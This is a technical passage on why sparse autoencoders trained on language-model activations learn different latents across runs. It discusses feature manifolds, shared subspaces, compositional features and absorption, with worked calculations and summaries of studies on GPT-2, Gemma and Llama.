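Comparing the runs by cosine similarity would rarely reveal that the borders on the circle are arbitrary. With eight evenly spaced latents, neighbouring directions are 45 degrees apart, so every latent in the first run is within 22.5 degrees of one in the second, however the second set is rotated. Each such pair has a cosine similarity of at least 0.92, so all eight count as matched at the usual threshold of 0.7.

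| Latents on the circle | Largest possible angle to the nearest partner | Lowest possible cosine | Random rotations that leave the latents unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90° | 0 | 49% |
| 3 | 60° | 0.50 | 24% |
| 4 | 45° | 0.71 | none |
| 8 | 22.5° | 0.92 | none |

Only a circle with three or fewer latents can produce a mismatch, and even these latents would not look very unstable. Over many runs, each latent would reappear about 76% of the time if the circle has three latents and about half the time if it has two. The unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues describe reappear in at most 5% of runs.

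Fine tiling should even make latents look stable, because each latent on a finely divided curve has close neighbours in its own dictionary and a close partner in every other run. This may partly explain why Lim and colleagues found that crowded latents are more stable.

Two latents can have a high cosine similarity and still differ substantially in what they respond to. In two rings of eight latents offset by half a step, matched latents have similar directions but share only half of the points they fire on. With random rotations, matched latents would typically share three quarters of these points, and their firing patterns would have a correlation of about 0.75. Lim and colleagues measured a median correlation of 0.90 for matched latents in real SAEs, which is higher than random borders between separate regions would give. However, overlapping regions, like those for the character count,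 would raise the expected correlation, so this comparison does not rule out arbitrary borders.

Latents from different runs can match less closely on surfaces in more dimensions. If one run places $2d$ latents on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, at the two ends of $d$ perpendicular axes, and a second run has the same arrangement randomly rotated, a latent's nearest partner can have a cosine as low as $1/\sqrt{d}$. On average, about 10% of latents have no partner with a cosine above 0.7 in three dimensions, 39% in five and 84% in ten. From about 15 dimensions, the typical latent would reappear in under 5% of runs.

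More latents would close the gaps, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Optimal Reconstruction from Linear Queries* (2026) bounds how many circular caps of a given size are needed to cover a sphere. With caps as wide as the 0.7 threshold allows, its lower limit is 25 latents in 10 dimensions, about 350 in 20 and more than half a million in 50. So a manifold with enough dimensions could in principle produce latents that almost never reappear. But of the examples above, the night sky needs only three dimensions and the character count about six.

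A related limit depends on how many latents fire together. Suppose one run has a latent with direction $a$, and another run can reconstruct $a$ exactly as a sum of $m$ latents with positive activations. If no two of these latents have a negative cosine, at least one must have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{m}$ or more with $a$. A match at 0.7 is therefore guaranteed only if $m$ is at most 2. A cosine as low as 0.10, like that of Paulo and Belrose's latent for Supreme Court citations, would require at least 100 latents, more than the 64 that Gerasimov and colleagues allowed for a whole token.

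Arbitrary cut points therefore poorly explain the latents that have no close counterpart. Paulo and Belrose found that the cosines of matched pairs have two peaks, one at high values and one at low values, while rotated rings would produce only the high one. The meanings do not fit either, because matched latents can respond to things that are not neighbouring parts of one scale. In one pair with a cosine of 0.44, the first latent fires on abbreviated names of places and institutions in legal citations, and the second fires on punctuation marks.

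### Uneven data and fixed ends

The exact tie also requires the data to be spread evenly around the circle, and the effect of an uneven spread depends on its shape. Suppose one side is slightly denser, with density proportional to $1 + \varepsilon\cos\theta$. If the latents stay evenly spaced, rotating them still doesn't change the average error, because the changes on the dense and sparse sides cancel. But training would move the latents a little closer together on the dense side, which makes some rotations slightly better than others. With $n$ latents, the difference is of order $\varepsilon^n$, or around three parts in a million for eight latents and $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

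Clusters have a much larger effect. If the activations form eight tight clusters 45 degrees apart, eight latents that point at the clusters have almost no error. Rotating the latents by 22.5 degrees puts every cluster midway between two latents and raises the error to $\sin^2 22.5°$, or about 0.15. Every well-trained run should therefore find the same eight directions.

The weekday ring is an example, with seven clusters. An SAE that gives it seven latents has a clear best solution. An SAE that gives it only four would do best to group six of the days into adjacent pairs and leave one alone, which it can do in seven ways. If the days were equally common and equally spaced, all seven groupings would have the same loss. The real ring is unevenly spaced, so they would be near ties at best. Clustering thus reduces the choice to a few options, and whether runs still differ depends on how many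 latents each run has for the ring.

Many scales also have ends, which rule out rotation. If the data lie evenly along an arc, the error is lowest when every latent covers an equal length. The first region must start at one end and the last must finish at the other, so the equal lengths fix every border.

Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of three different sizes divided the character count into very similar ranges, and they suggest that the start of the line acts as an anchor. They call this division canonical "in some sense", although they also found latents for the same range that respond most strongly to different line widths. Bassi and Tomar's results also suggest an anchor at the start, since the latents for indentation and for table rows favour the value zero over positions further along.

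The way people write a quantity can also determine the borders. Among latents for calendar years, Bhalla and colleagues found some that fire on one final digit, and so once every ten years, and others that carry information about the decade. These divisions follow the digits of the date, so another run could easily find them again. None of these studies compared runs that differ only in seed, but together they suggest that language often determines borders that the argument alone does not settle.

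### How many latents a manifold takes up

Runs could also differ in the *number* of latents they spend on a manifold. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat this as a budgeting problem. An SAE has $N$ latents to share among features. Feature $i$ is present on a fraction $p_i$ of inputs, and if it gets $n_i$ latents, it adds an average loss of $L_i(n_i)$ to each of those inputs. The best dictionary minimises

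$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

This assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real SAEs violate both assumptions.

One latent is enough for a simple on-or-off feature, but a feature manifold can use many, because each finer tiling lowers the loss a little further. When Michaud and colleagues trained L1-penalized SAEs on a circle, the loss kept falling until dozens of latents covered the circle. An SAE may therefore reach a lower loss by dividing a common manifold more finely than by using a latent for a rare feature.

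To find out when this happens, they assume that the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on each feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$. A large $\alpha$ means rare features are very rare. A small $\beta$ means finer tiling reduces the loss slowly but keeps reducing it for a long time.

If $\alpha < \beta$, the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to its size $N$. If $\beta < \alpha$, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, and most new latents go to features the SAE has already found. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, a dictionary ten times larger would find only about five times as many features. In one simulation with a single manifold and otherwise discrete features, an SAE with 100 million latents found three million features.

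Michaud and colleagues' model suggests how manifolds could produce latents with no counterpart in another run, though they do not discuss seeds. In the best dictionary, the last latent assigned to a manifold lowers the loss by about as much as the last one assigned to a rare feature. Exchanging one for the other makes almost no difference to the loss, so one run could end with an extra latent on the manifold where another has a latent for a rare word. The rare-word latent would have no counterpart in the first run, and it would seldom fire, as is typical of unstable latents. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction, and two rare features that lower the loss by similar amounts could produce the same result without any manifold.

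It is also unclear whether real SAEs tile manifolds this finely. Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 for hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, but their estimates of $\alpha$ are speculative. Estimates based on how language models improve with size range from 0.07 to 0.34, which would make $\beta < \alpha$. The team also infers an $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.7 from how often latents fire, but this is doubtful because the slopes they measured, 0.57 to 0.74, correspond to $1 + \alpha$ in their own formula.

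Their toy experiments give a reason to expect less tiling. On a hollow sphere every point has the same distance from the centre, but real features usually vary in strength as well. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance vary between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped tiling. The loss levelled off at about $2d$ latents for a manifold in $d$ dimensions, probably because the latents formed a set of axes, with one latent for each end of each axis. (If the data have no preferred axes, runs could still choose different ones, but that is an ambiguity of flat subspaces and has nothing to do with borders on a curve.)

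This result may not carry over to TopK SAEs. Michaud and colleagues tested ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, in which each latent has its own threshold for firing. Doubling a vector's length lets it clear a latent's threshold over a wider range of angles, so a latent can't easily cover the same narrow range at every length. In a TopK SAE, only the k highest-ranking latents fire, and apart from the effect of biases, doubling a vector's length doesn't change which latents those are. A TopK SAE could therefore divide a manifold by angle alone. Most of the studies that found large differences between seeds used TopK SAEs.

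Real dictionaries give some evidence against very fine tiling. If many latents shared one low-dimensional manifold, each should have a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, Michaud and colleagues found only between 10 and 100 latents whose cosine similarity to a neighbour was above 0.97. In the one SAE they examined more closely, all of those neighbours were dead. But a circle needs about 26 latents before neighbouring directions are that close, so this test would miss coarser tilings.

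### Capture, shattering and dilution

So far each latent has had its own region of the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues point out that this is only one of three ways in which an SAE can represent it:

- In *capture*, a small fixed group of latents fires on the whole manifold, with no more latents than the manifold has dimensions. For a circle, two latents at right angles span the plane.
- In *shattering*, many latents each fire on their own region, and few fire at once, as with the ring of eight.
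- In *dilution*, there are also many latents, but several fire at every point, and the active group changes gradually along the manifold.

Under shattering, a latent usually has a close match in another run, because one or two latents are enough to reconstruct each point. Under dilution, one run may use nine latents for a point that another run represents with one, and the closest of the nine may have a cosine of only 0.33 with that one latent. This would fit the finding that runs overlap less when $k$ is larger, since a larger $k$ lets more latents help reconstruct each point.

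Bhalla and colleagues tested the three regimes on synthetic data built from known manifolds. They took eight shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, made six versions of each and placed all 48 manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and values of $k$ from 3 to 25. For each manifold, they measured how much of its variation the SAE could reconstruct with a few latents.

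Capture was best near $k = 4$. At smaller $k$, unrelated groups of latents each represented part of a manifold, while at larger $k$, many redundant latents fired at each point. Changing $k$, which controls sparsity, can therefore change the kind of representation an SAE learns from the same data.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 activations from Llama 3.1 8B. None of them represented a manifold with a compact group of latents. When Bhalla and colleagues let more latents contribute, reconstruction kept improving even after the number of latents was well past the manifold's number of dimensions. Individual latents were selective for particular days or years, but their regions overlapped, so Bhalla and colleagues place current SAEs in the dilution regime.

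Because no single latent reveals the manifold, they also needed a way to find the latents that belong together. They used the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. Let $s_i$ be $+1$ if latent $i$ fires on an input and $-1$ if it does not. The model gives each pattern of firing a probability

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

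Here $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly latents $i$ and $j$ are linked after controlling for all the others. It is positive if they tend to fire together and negative if one tends not to fire when the other does. Capture gives positive couplings within a group, shattering gives negative ones, and dilution gives a mixture. A clustering algorithm then groups latents with strong couplings of either sign.

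In an SAE trained on Llama 3.1 8B, the method recovered groups of latents for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group that Bhalla and colleagues had not looked for, which tracks the degree of measurement error in scientific text. In a small comparison of three latents from each of three manifolds, the Ising couplings separated the manifolds clearly, but the cosine similarity of decoder directions did not. Latents for distant parts of the same feature's manifold can point in very different directions.

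The claim that different runs give "equally valid" dictionaries remains an interpretation of these results. Bhalla and colleagues did not test it by training SAEs that differ only in seed. Their closest test compared SAEs with different architectures, sizes and levels of sparsity. The decoder directions aligned only weakly across these SAEs. The activations also aligned weakly on random text, but they aligned strongly on the points of a single manifold.

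This is expected if the SAEs preserve the same shape but divide it differently. However, SAEs with different architectures minimise different losses, so they could disagree even if each had a single best dictionary. They also differed in how well they reconstructed the activations. One design, SpaDE, explained only about 62% of the variance, while most of the others explained around 85%. The comparison therefore cannot show an exact tie between different ways of dividing the shape.

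## Interchangeable directions within a shared flat subspace

Training runs can also learn different directions when the model's features are discrete but share a flat subspace. A flat subspace consists of all the sums and multiples of a few directions. Suppose a model has 20 on-or-off features, each for a different word beginning such as "Tro" or "Div", and all 20 directions lie in one plane. Three latents pointing 120 degrees apart can reconstruct any point in that plane, and so can the same three after any rotation. The choice of which directions serve as axes is therefore arbitrary, whereas on a curved manifold the arbitrary choice is where one latent's region ends and the next begins.

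An SAE's only exact symmetries are reordering and rescaling its latents, so the choice of directions is not completely free. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that an approximate freedom can remain within a group of latents that fire together.

 

Sparsity can also favour the true directions. If only one of the 20 features is present at a time, a dictionary with a latent for each feature needs one active latent, while a rotated dictionary usually needs two. But if several features are present together, their sum is a single point in the plane, and any two latents on either side of that point can reproduce it exactly, so the true directions have no advantage. The uniqueness theorem that Song and colleagues adapted does not apply here because it requires that no two combinations of active directions give the same vector, and three directions in a plane are enough to break that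 condition.

### How many dimensions the unstable latents occupy

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable latents are different axes for a region of activation space that every run finds. They measured the region's size using effective rank, a version of matrix rank that need not be a whole number. Roy and Vetterli introduced this measure in *The Effective Rank* (2007).

Take a set of latents and look for the axis along which their decoder directions have the largest total squared length. Then look for the best axis at right angles to it, and so on. The square root of the total along axis $k$ is the singular value $\sigma_k$. The ordinary rank is the number of singular values above zero, so a tiny stray component adds a whole dimension. The effective rank instead depends on how evenly the singular values are spread:

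$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

Three equal singular values give an effective rank of 3. Singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give an effective rank of 1.9, although the ordinary rank is still 3.

In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, Gerasimov and colleagues found these values for latents grouped by reappearance rate:

| Reappearance rate | Effective rank as a share of 768 | Effective rank |
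|---|---|---|
| At most 0.01 | 0.59 | 451 |
| At most 0.05 | 0.65 | 498 |
| At least 0.95 | 0.81 | 621 |
| At least 0.99 | 0.80 | 617 |

A larger set of directions tends to fill the space more evenly, so they compared sets of equal size. They don't give that size, but it must be at least about 620, because a set's effective rank can't exceed its number of members, and at most about 1,600, the number of unstable latents.

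Even random directions have an effective rank below the full dimension. In *Optimized Analog Information Multiplexing Across Custom-Tailored MetaCavity Configurations* (2019), a paper on microwave signals, random 8-by-8 matrices had an average effective rank of 6.5, or 81% of the maximum. For random directions in 768 dimensions, the expected effective rank is about 80% of the maximum with 768 latents and 93% with 1,600. So the stable latents are spread about as widely as random directions, or somewhat less. The unstable latents are clearly more concentrated than random directions, but they still occupy a region of 450 to 500 dimensions, which is most of the space.

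Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the region may come from the model's attention layers, which move information between tokens. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) found in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* that attention outputs effectively use only about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The 60% is close to the figure for unstable latents, but nobody has traced those latents to attention. Attention is unlikely to be the whole cause, because Paulo and Belrose found many unshared latents in SAEs trained on MLP outputs.

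### Whether different runs find the same region

The overlap between two $k$-dimensional subspaces is the average share of squared length that a direction in one keeps when projected onto the other. It is 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if every direction in one is perpendicular to every direction in the other. A floor and a wall share one direction, and their remaining directions are perpendicular, so their overlap is 1/2.

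Large subspaces overlap a lot by chance. *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods* (2025) proves that two random $k$-dimensional subspaces of a $D$-dimensional space have an expected overlap of $k/D$. This is 2/3 for two planes in three-dimensional space, and 59% to 65% for subspaces of 450 to 500 dimensions in GPT-2. An overlap of 65% between the unstable regions of two runs would therefore not be evidence of shared structure.

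Gerasimov and colleagues ran a more informative test. They took the leading $r$ axes of one run's unstable latents and measured how much of the squared length of another run's unstable latents those axes captured. They compared this with how much the same number of axes captured within a single run. On average across pairs of the 96 runs, one run's axes closely approximated the other run's latents.

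Unrelated axes would capture only $r/768$ on average, so a close match at small $r$ is good evidence that the runs share a region. At large $r$ a match is weak evidence, since all 768 axes together capture everything. The paper gives a random baseline only for a synthetic model, not for GPT-2. It also doesn't report how well the leading axes of *stable* latents capture the unstable ones, so some of the agreement could come from directions that are common throughout the dictionary.

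A classifier provides some evidence that unstable latents occupy their own region of decoder space. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a logistic regression to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions alone, and it did about as well on a different run as on the original. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unstable latents it finds with the share of its "unstable" labels that are correct, was about 0.73 for latents that never reappeared and 0.67 for those with a reappearance rate of at most 0.1. If a tenth of the latents are unstable, labelling every latent unstable would score only 0.18.

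However, this is not direct evidence of a flat subspace. A linear classifier separates directions by which side of a boundary they fall on, so it would do poorly if stable and unstable latents were each spread evenly in all directions within their own subspaces. Its success suggests that at least one group leans towards one side, which a subspace alone would not produce.

The size of the region helps explain why unstable latents almost never reappear. In 500 dimensions, even the closest of 1,600 random directions typically has a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given latent, far below the matching threshold of 0.7. Curves that need only a few dimensions can't easily produce such poor matches. But a large region also weakens the case for ambiguity, because it has room for hundreds of features that an SAE could in principle identify individually.

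### A synthetic model with features in a plane

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether crowding features into a few dimensions is enough to make latents unstable. They built artificial activations from 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty of the features have directions spread through the whole space, and the other 20 lie in a single plane. Each activation is the sum of eight features, all with strength 1. The researchers then trained TopK SAEs on these activations from different seeds.

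The SAEs recovered the 80 ordinary features almost perfectly in every run. The planar features had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25, and the latents matched to them pointed in noticeably different directions from the true features. This difference between ordinary and planar features persisted when the researchers changed the number of active features and the dimension of the shared subspace.

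The ambiguity arises because about half of the activations contain at least two planar features, and the SAE receives only their sum. Two suitable latents can reproduce that sum whether or not they match the true features. Only about a third contain exactly one planar feature, where a latent with the right direction would let the SAE use one fewer of its eight active latents.

But a free choice of directions *within* the plane can't explain a reappearance rate of 0.25. If each run placed 20 latents at random angles in the plane, a latent from one run would have a partner in another run within 46 degrees, close enough to match at 0.7, more than 99% of the time. With only five latents per run, it would still have a match 77% of the time.

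Many of the learned latents must therefore lie partly or wholly outside the plane. Suppose a share $q$ of a latent's squared length lies in the plane and the rest points in unrelated directions in different runs. Its cosine with even a well-aligned partner from another run is then about $q$, so the two fail to match if $q$ is below roughly 0.7. Such a latent might mix planar features with ordinary ones. Alternatively, a few latents may cover the plane while the others represent something else.

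The appendix is consistent with either possibility. It reports that the latents matched to planar features have a lower effective rank than the others and that their subspaces overlap across runs more than expected by chance, but it does not show that the latents stay in the plane. Exceeding chance also requires little overlap, since two random planes in 32 dimensions overlap by only 6% on average.

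Gerasimov and colleagues then looked for the planar features in what the SAE failed to reconstruct. They selected activations on which exactly one unstable latent fired. Let $h$ be the activation, $\hat{h}$ its reconstruction and $\hat{g}$ the unstable latent's contribution. If the SAE has the ordinary features right, then

$$h - \hat{h} + \hat{g} \approx g$$

where $g$ is the true planar feature. Subtracting the reconstruction removes the ordinary features, and adding back $\hat{g}$ restores the part that the unstable latent had supplied. The researchers grouped the resulting vectors into as many clusters as there were planar features and replaced the unstable decoder directions with the cluster centres. The new directions were substantially closer to the true ones.

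So the activations still contained evidence of separate features that the dictionary had missed. The method is not a practical remedy, because it requires knowing how many features to look for. Explained variance did not improve when the researchers froze the improved directions and retrained the encoder. The correct directions may reconstruct the activations little or no better than many wrong ones, though a simple encoder could also be unable to use them well.

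### From the synthetic plane to GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues say that their evidence supports one possible mechanism but does not prove that it produces every unstable latent in a real model. One reason for caution is that the unstable features are more densely packed than the rest in the synthetic data, but less densely packed in GPT-2. The synthetic plane has ten features per dimension, compared with 2.5 for the ordinary features. In GPT-2, there are about three unstable latents for each dimension of their region, compared with 21 latents per dimension in the dictionary as a whole.

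The region could still consist of many small, crowded planes, which the effective rank of the whole region would not reveal. But latents in such planes should have close neighbours. With 20 latents spaced evenly around a plane, each has an average cosine of 0.53 with its ten nearest neighbours. Lim and colleagues found that the unstable latents tend to be the isolated ones in both GPT-2 and Pythia. This counts against the simplest version of the account but doesn't rule out the others, because latents that lie mostly outside their planes would be less crowded.

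### Why a shared subspace does not reveal its contents

Even if every run recovered exactly the same subspace, that would not show whether the model uses it for separate features or for a continuous quantity. Every circle lies in a plane, and the curve that represents the character count lies almost entirely in six dimensions. If different runs divided such a curve among their latents differently, those latents would still span the same subspace.

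Effective rank and overlap can't distinguish these cases because both depend only on the decoder directions. Eight latents whose decoder directions are spaced evenly around a plane have an effective rank of 2 whether the activations form a circle, cluster at eight points or fill a disc. Bhalla and colleagues therefore used the latents' firing patterns to look for manifolds.

They also prove a theorem about when a small group of latents captures a $k$-dimensional subspace. One condition is that every pair of directions in the dictionary has an absolute cosine below $1/(2k-1)$, which is 1/3 for a plane. Any three latents in a plane include a pair with an absolute cosine of at least 1/2, so the theorem does not cover planes with three or more latents. Where it applies, it guarantees that the latents span the right subspace but does not determine their exact directions.

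The content of the unstable latents slightly favours separate features. Spelling patterns do not form an obvious scale, and some of the explanations that Gerasimov and colleagues collected combine unrelated patterns. One latent fires on words starting with "wa", "por" or "po", and another on words starting with "Whit" or "Wal". A direction that mixes several word-fragment features would behave like this, and another run could mix them differently. However, these are selected examples, and a language model wrote the explanations from a few contexts, so the odd groupings may partly come from its summaries.

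## Compositional and hierarchical features

Features can also combine and nest. A blue square is both blue and square, and a comma is also a punctuation mark. A dictionary can contain latents for the parts, the wholes or some of each, so two runs could have different latents without either being wrong.

### Parts, wholes and a seventh latent

Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle). Each input is one coloured shape, and its activation vector is the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction. An SAE with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so two latents are active on every input. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, so only one is active. Both reconstruct the input perfectly, but the larger one is sparser.

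Now suppose the SAE has seven latents and the nine combinations are equally common. It can keep the six basic latents and use the seventh for one combination, such as blue squares. Blue squares then need one active latent and the other eight combinations still need two, so the mean L0 falls from 2 to

$$\frac{1 + 8 \times 2}{9} \approx 1.89$$

A latent for red circles, or for any other combination, would lower it by the same amount. The nine possible dictionaries are in an exact tie, so the starting weights determine which one a run learns. Two runs would always share the six basic latents but would have the same seventh latent only one time in nine. (In a TopK SAE, L0 is fixed, so the saving is a free slot that another latent can use to improve the reconstruction.)

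When some combinations are more common than others, compound latents no longer reduce the mean L0 equally. A compound latent replaces two active latents with one whenever it fires, so it lowers the mean L0 by the frequency of its combination. If blue squares make up 20% of inputs and every other combination 10%, a "blue square" latent lowers the mean L0 from 2 to 1.8, while any other compound lowers it only to 1.9, so every well-trained run should learn "blue square".

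These figures assume that the SAE keeps all six basic latents, but it could do better by treating one value as the default. Suppose the default shape is a square. Three latents point towards "red square", "green square" and "blue square", and each fires on everything of its colour. Two more latents turn the square into a circle or a triangle. These five latents reconstruct all nine inputs with a mean L0 of 1.67. Any of the six colours and shapes could be the default, so there is another tie, between six dictionaries. An L1 penalty would not favour these dictionaries over the basic latents, because their activations would add up to 2.36 on average, compared with 2 for the basic latents.

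Composition therefore predicts differences between dictionary *sizes*, since going from six latents to nine can replace every latent. It predicts differences between *seeds* only where several choices are nearly tied. Near ties should be common, because real text probably contains many combinations with similar frequencies. But they should mostly affect rare combinations that are barely worth a latent, because a very common combination would get one in every run. This fits the finding that unstable latents tend to fire less often, but it does not explain the many unmatched latents that Paulo and Belrose found firing more often than shared ones.

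Comparing two ways of matching latents provides another check on whether unmatched latents are compounds. If "blue" and "square" are at right angles and equally strong, a "blue square" latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each of them, just above the usual threshold of 0.7. Suppose one run has "blue", "square" and "blue square", and the other has only "blue" and "square". Nearest-neighbour matching would count "blue square" as a match for "blue". Hungarian matching would not, because it matches latents one-to-one and would pair "blue" with "blue". The two methods should therefore disagree often if many unmatched latents are compounds of two parts that the other run represents separately. Paulo and Belrose found that the methods gave nearly the same share of matched latents. Compounds of three or more parts could still go unmatched under both methods, since their cosine similarity with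 each part can be 0.58 or less.

### Moving latents between SAEs of different sizes

Leask and colleagues tested the prediction about size on eight SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. Their first method, stitching, inserts a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent adds information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a *novel latent*. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, so the reconstruction now includes it twice, and they call the latent a *reconstruction latent*.

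Latents were sorted by cosine similarity because testing every combination would take too long. A latent from the larger SAE counts as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller one is below 0.7. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. One of them fires on "make sure", and its cosine similarity with its closest counterparts in the smallest SAE is only about 0.3. Adding all the novel latents to the smallest SAE cut its reconstruction error by almost 10%.

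Reconstruction latents from the larger SAE cannot simply be added to the smaller one, so Leask and colleagues used them to replace the similar latents already there. These swaps almost always lowered L0. Some reconstruction latents were similar to several latents in the smaller SAE, as a "blue square" latent would be to separate "blue" and "square" latents.

Leask and colleagues also compared SAEs of the same size and found that 94% of latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7, compared with 57% for the two smallest SAEs, which differ in size. So in these SAEs, composition could coexist with strong agreement between runs. However, these SAEs used an L1 penalty, and most of the evidence for large differences between seeds comes from TopK SAEs.

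The second method uses a meta-SAE to look for parts inside a latent. The meta-SAE rebuilds each decoder direction of another SAE from a few "meta-latents", which are shared across directions. Leask and colleagues trained one with 2,304 meta-latents on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE, using an average of four meta-latents per direction. It explained 55% of the variance in the directions. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

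To test whether the breakdowns made sense, they gave GPT-4o-mini the explanations of one latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent's own explanation from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They also replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from an ordinary SAE of similar size and retrained the encoder. The meta-SAE performed only slightly worse, which suggests that latents in small SAEs can serve as parts of latents in large ones.

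### Composition or correlation

Successfully breaking latents down into meta-latents does not by itself show that the model composes its features. GPT-2 might build its representation of Einstein from a "scientist" feature and a "German" feature that later layers use separately, or it might have a single Einstein feature whose direction is close to those of its features for other scientists. A meta-SAE works only with decoder directions and would give the same result in both cases. If every latent in a family has a share $q$ of its squared length along a common direction, one meta-latent for that direction explains a share $q$ of the variance, whether or not the model uses the direction on its own.

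The 55% is still informative, because unrelated directions in 768 dimensions would share much less. But the remaining 45% could be unique to each latent, in which case the latents are not just sums of shared parts, or it could be more shared structure that four meta-latents at a time cannot capture.

The five-way test is also easier than it may seem, because the four wrong options were random latents and a shared topic was often enough to find the right one. The explanation of each meta-latent was also based on all the latents it fires on, including the one in the question. Some breakdowns look more like associations than parts. For example, a latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

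A causal experiment gives better evidence. If the shared component is a real part, removing it from the latent should change the specific behaviour that depends on it. Researchers studying absorption have done this for one kind of nested feature.

### Absorption step by step

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named and explained the effect in *A is for Absorption*. Suppose a parent feature, "starts with S", has a child feature, the word "short", that never occurs without it. Suppose also that their directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ are orthogonal unit vectors and that each feature has strength 1 when present.

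In the interpretable solution, each feature has its own latent, and both fire on "short". In the absorbed solution, the "short" latent also supplies the "starts with S" direction, so the parent latent can stay silent. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 describes how far the SAE has moved from the first solution to the second:

| | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder direction | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_2$ |
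| Decoder direction | $f_1$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |
| Activation on another S word | 1 | 0 |
| Activation on "short" | $1 - \delta$ | 1 |

On "short", the reconstruction is $(1-\delta)f_1 + f_2 + \delta f_1 = f_1 + f_2$, which is exact for every $\delta$. If the child occurs on a fraction $p$ of inputs and the parent occurs alone on a fraction $r$, the average sum of activations is

$$p(2 - \delta) + r$$

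An L1 penalty therefore keeps falling as $\delta$ rises, until the parent latent stops activating on "short". The child's decoder direction is longer than 1 here, and rescaling it to length 1 raises the child's activation, but the penalty still falls throughout. This is the simplest case of Dorrell's result that an optimal L1 dictionary never contains a latent that is active only when another is.

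Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a small experiment with four features. An SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the SAE learned the absorbed solution. When the child occurred with the parent 95% of the time and alone otherwise, absorption was partial, and the parent latent's activation fell from 1 to 0.67 when both were present.

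"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language-model SAE it tested. In one of the Gemma Scope SAEs, a latent fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction a linear classifier uses for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along the classifier's direction.

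Setting this latent to zero greatly weakened the model's preference for S when it had to name the word's first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from the latent, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect. So in this case the model uses the component, and the latent is a compound.

### When one latent replaces a whole family

Nesting can also produce the opposite result, in which a parent latent replaces its children. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) calculate when this gives a lower loss. They also call it absorption, but distinguish it from the effect that Chanin and colleagues measured, in which the parent fails to activate.

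Suppose "apple", "banana" and "pear" each have a direction $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is the shared "fruit" direction, $r_i$ is the direction specific to each fruit, and $\alpha$ scales that specific part. The $r_i$ are at right angles to $v$ and to one another. If $k$ fruits are present, the activation vector is $kv$ plus $\alpha$ times the sum of their $r_i$.

With a latent for each fruit, the reconstruction is exact and $k$ latents are active. If each active latent costs $\lambda$, the total cost is $\lambda k$. With only a "fruit" latent, one latent is active, but the SAE loses all the individual differences, so the cost is $\lambda + \alpha^2 k$. The single latent is cheaper when

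$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

The threshold is $2\alpha^2$ for two fruits and about $1.1\alpha^2$ for ten. If only one fruit is present at a time, separate latents always give a lower loss.

Calculating the costs directly on synthetic data gave a switching point within 15% of this threshold in all 30 settings, which checks the formula but not what SAEs learn. Trained TopK SAEs switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, they kept a parent latent together with latents for the individual differences.

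Zhang and colleagues then studied public SAEs for Pythia-160M, using families of nouns such as fruits. They measured how much more closely the decoder directions matched the parent than its children. Ranking the families by this gap gave roughly the order the theory predicted, with correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11 on families they had not used to develop the measure. They had first registered a different measure but dropped it because it depended mostly on family size.

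Adding a family's parent direction to the model's activations made the model more likely to name the category. Adding child directions had an equally large effect, so this experiment does not show that the model uses the parent separately.

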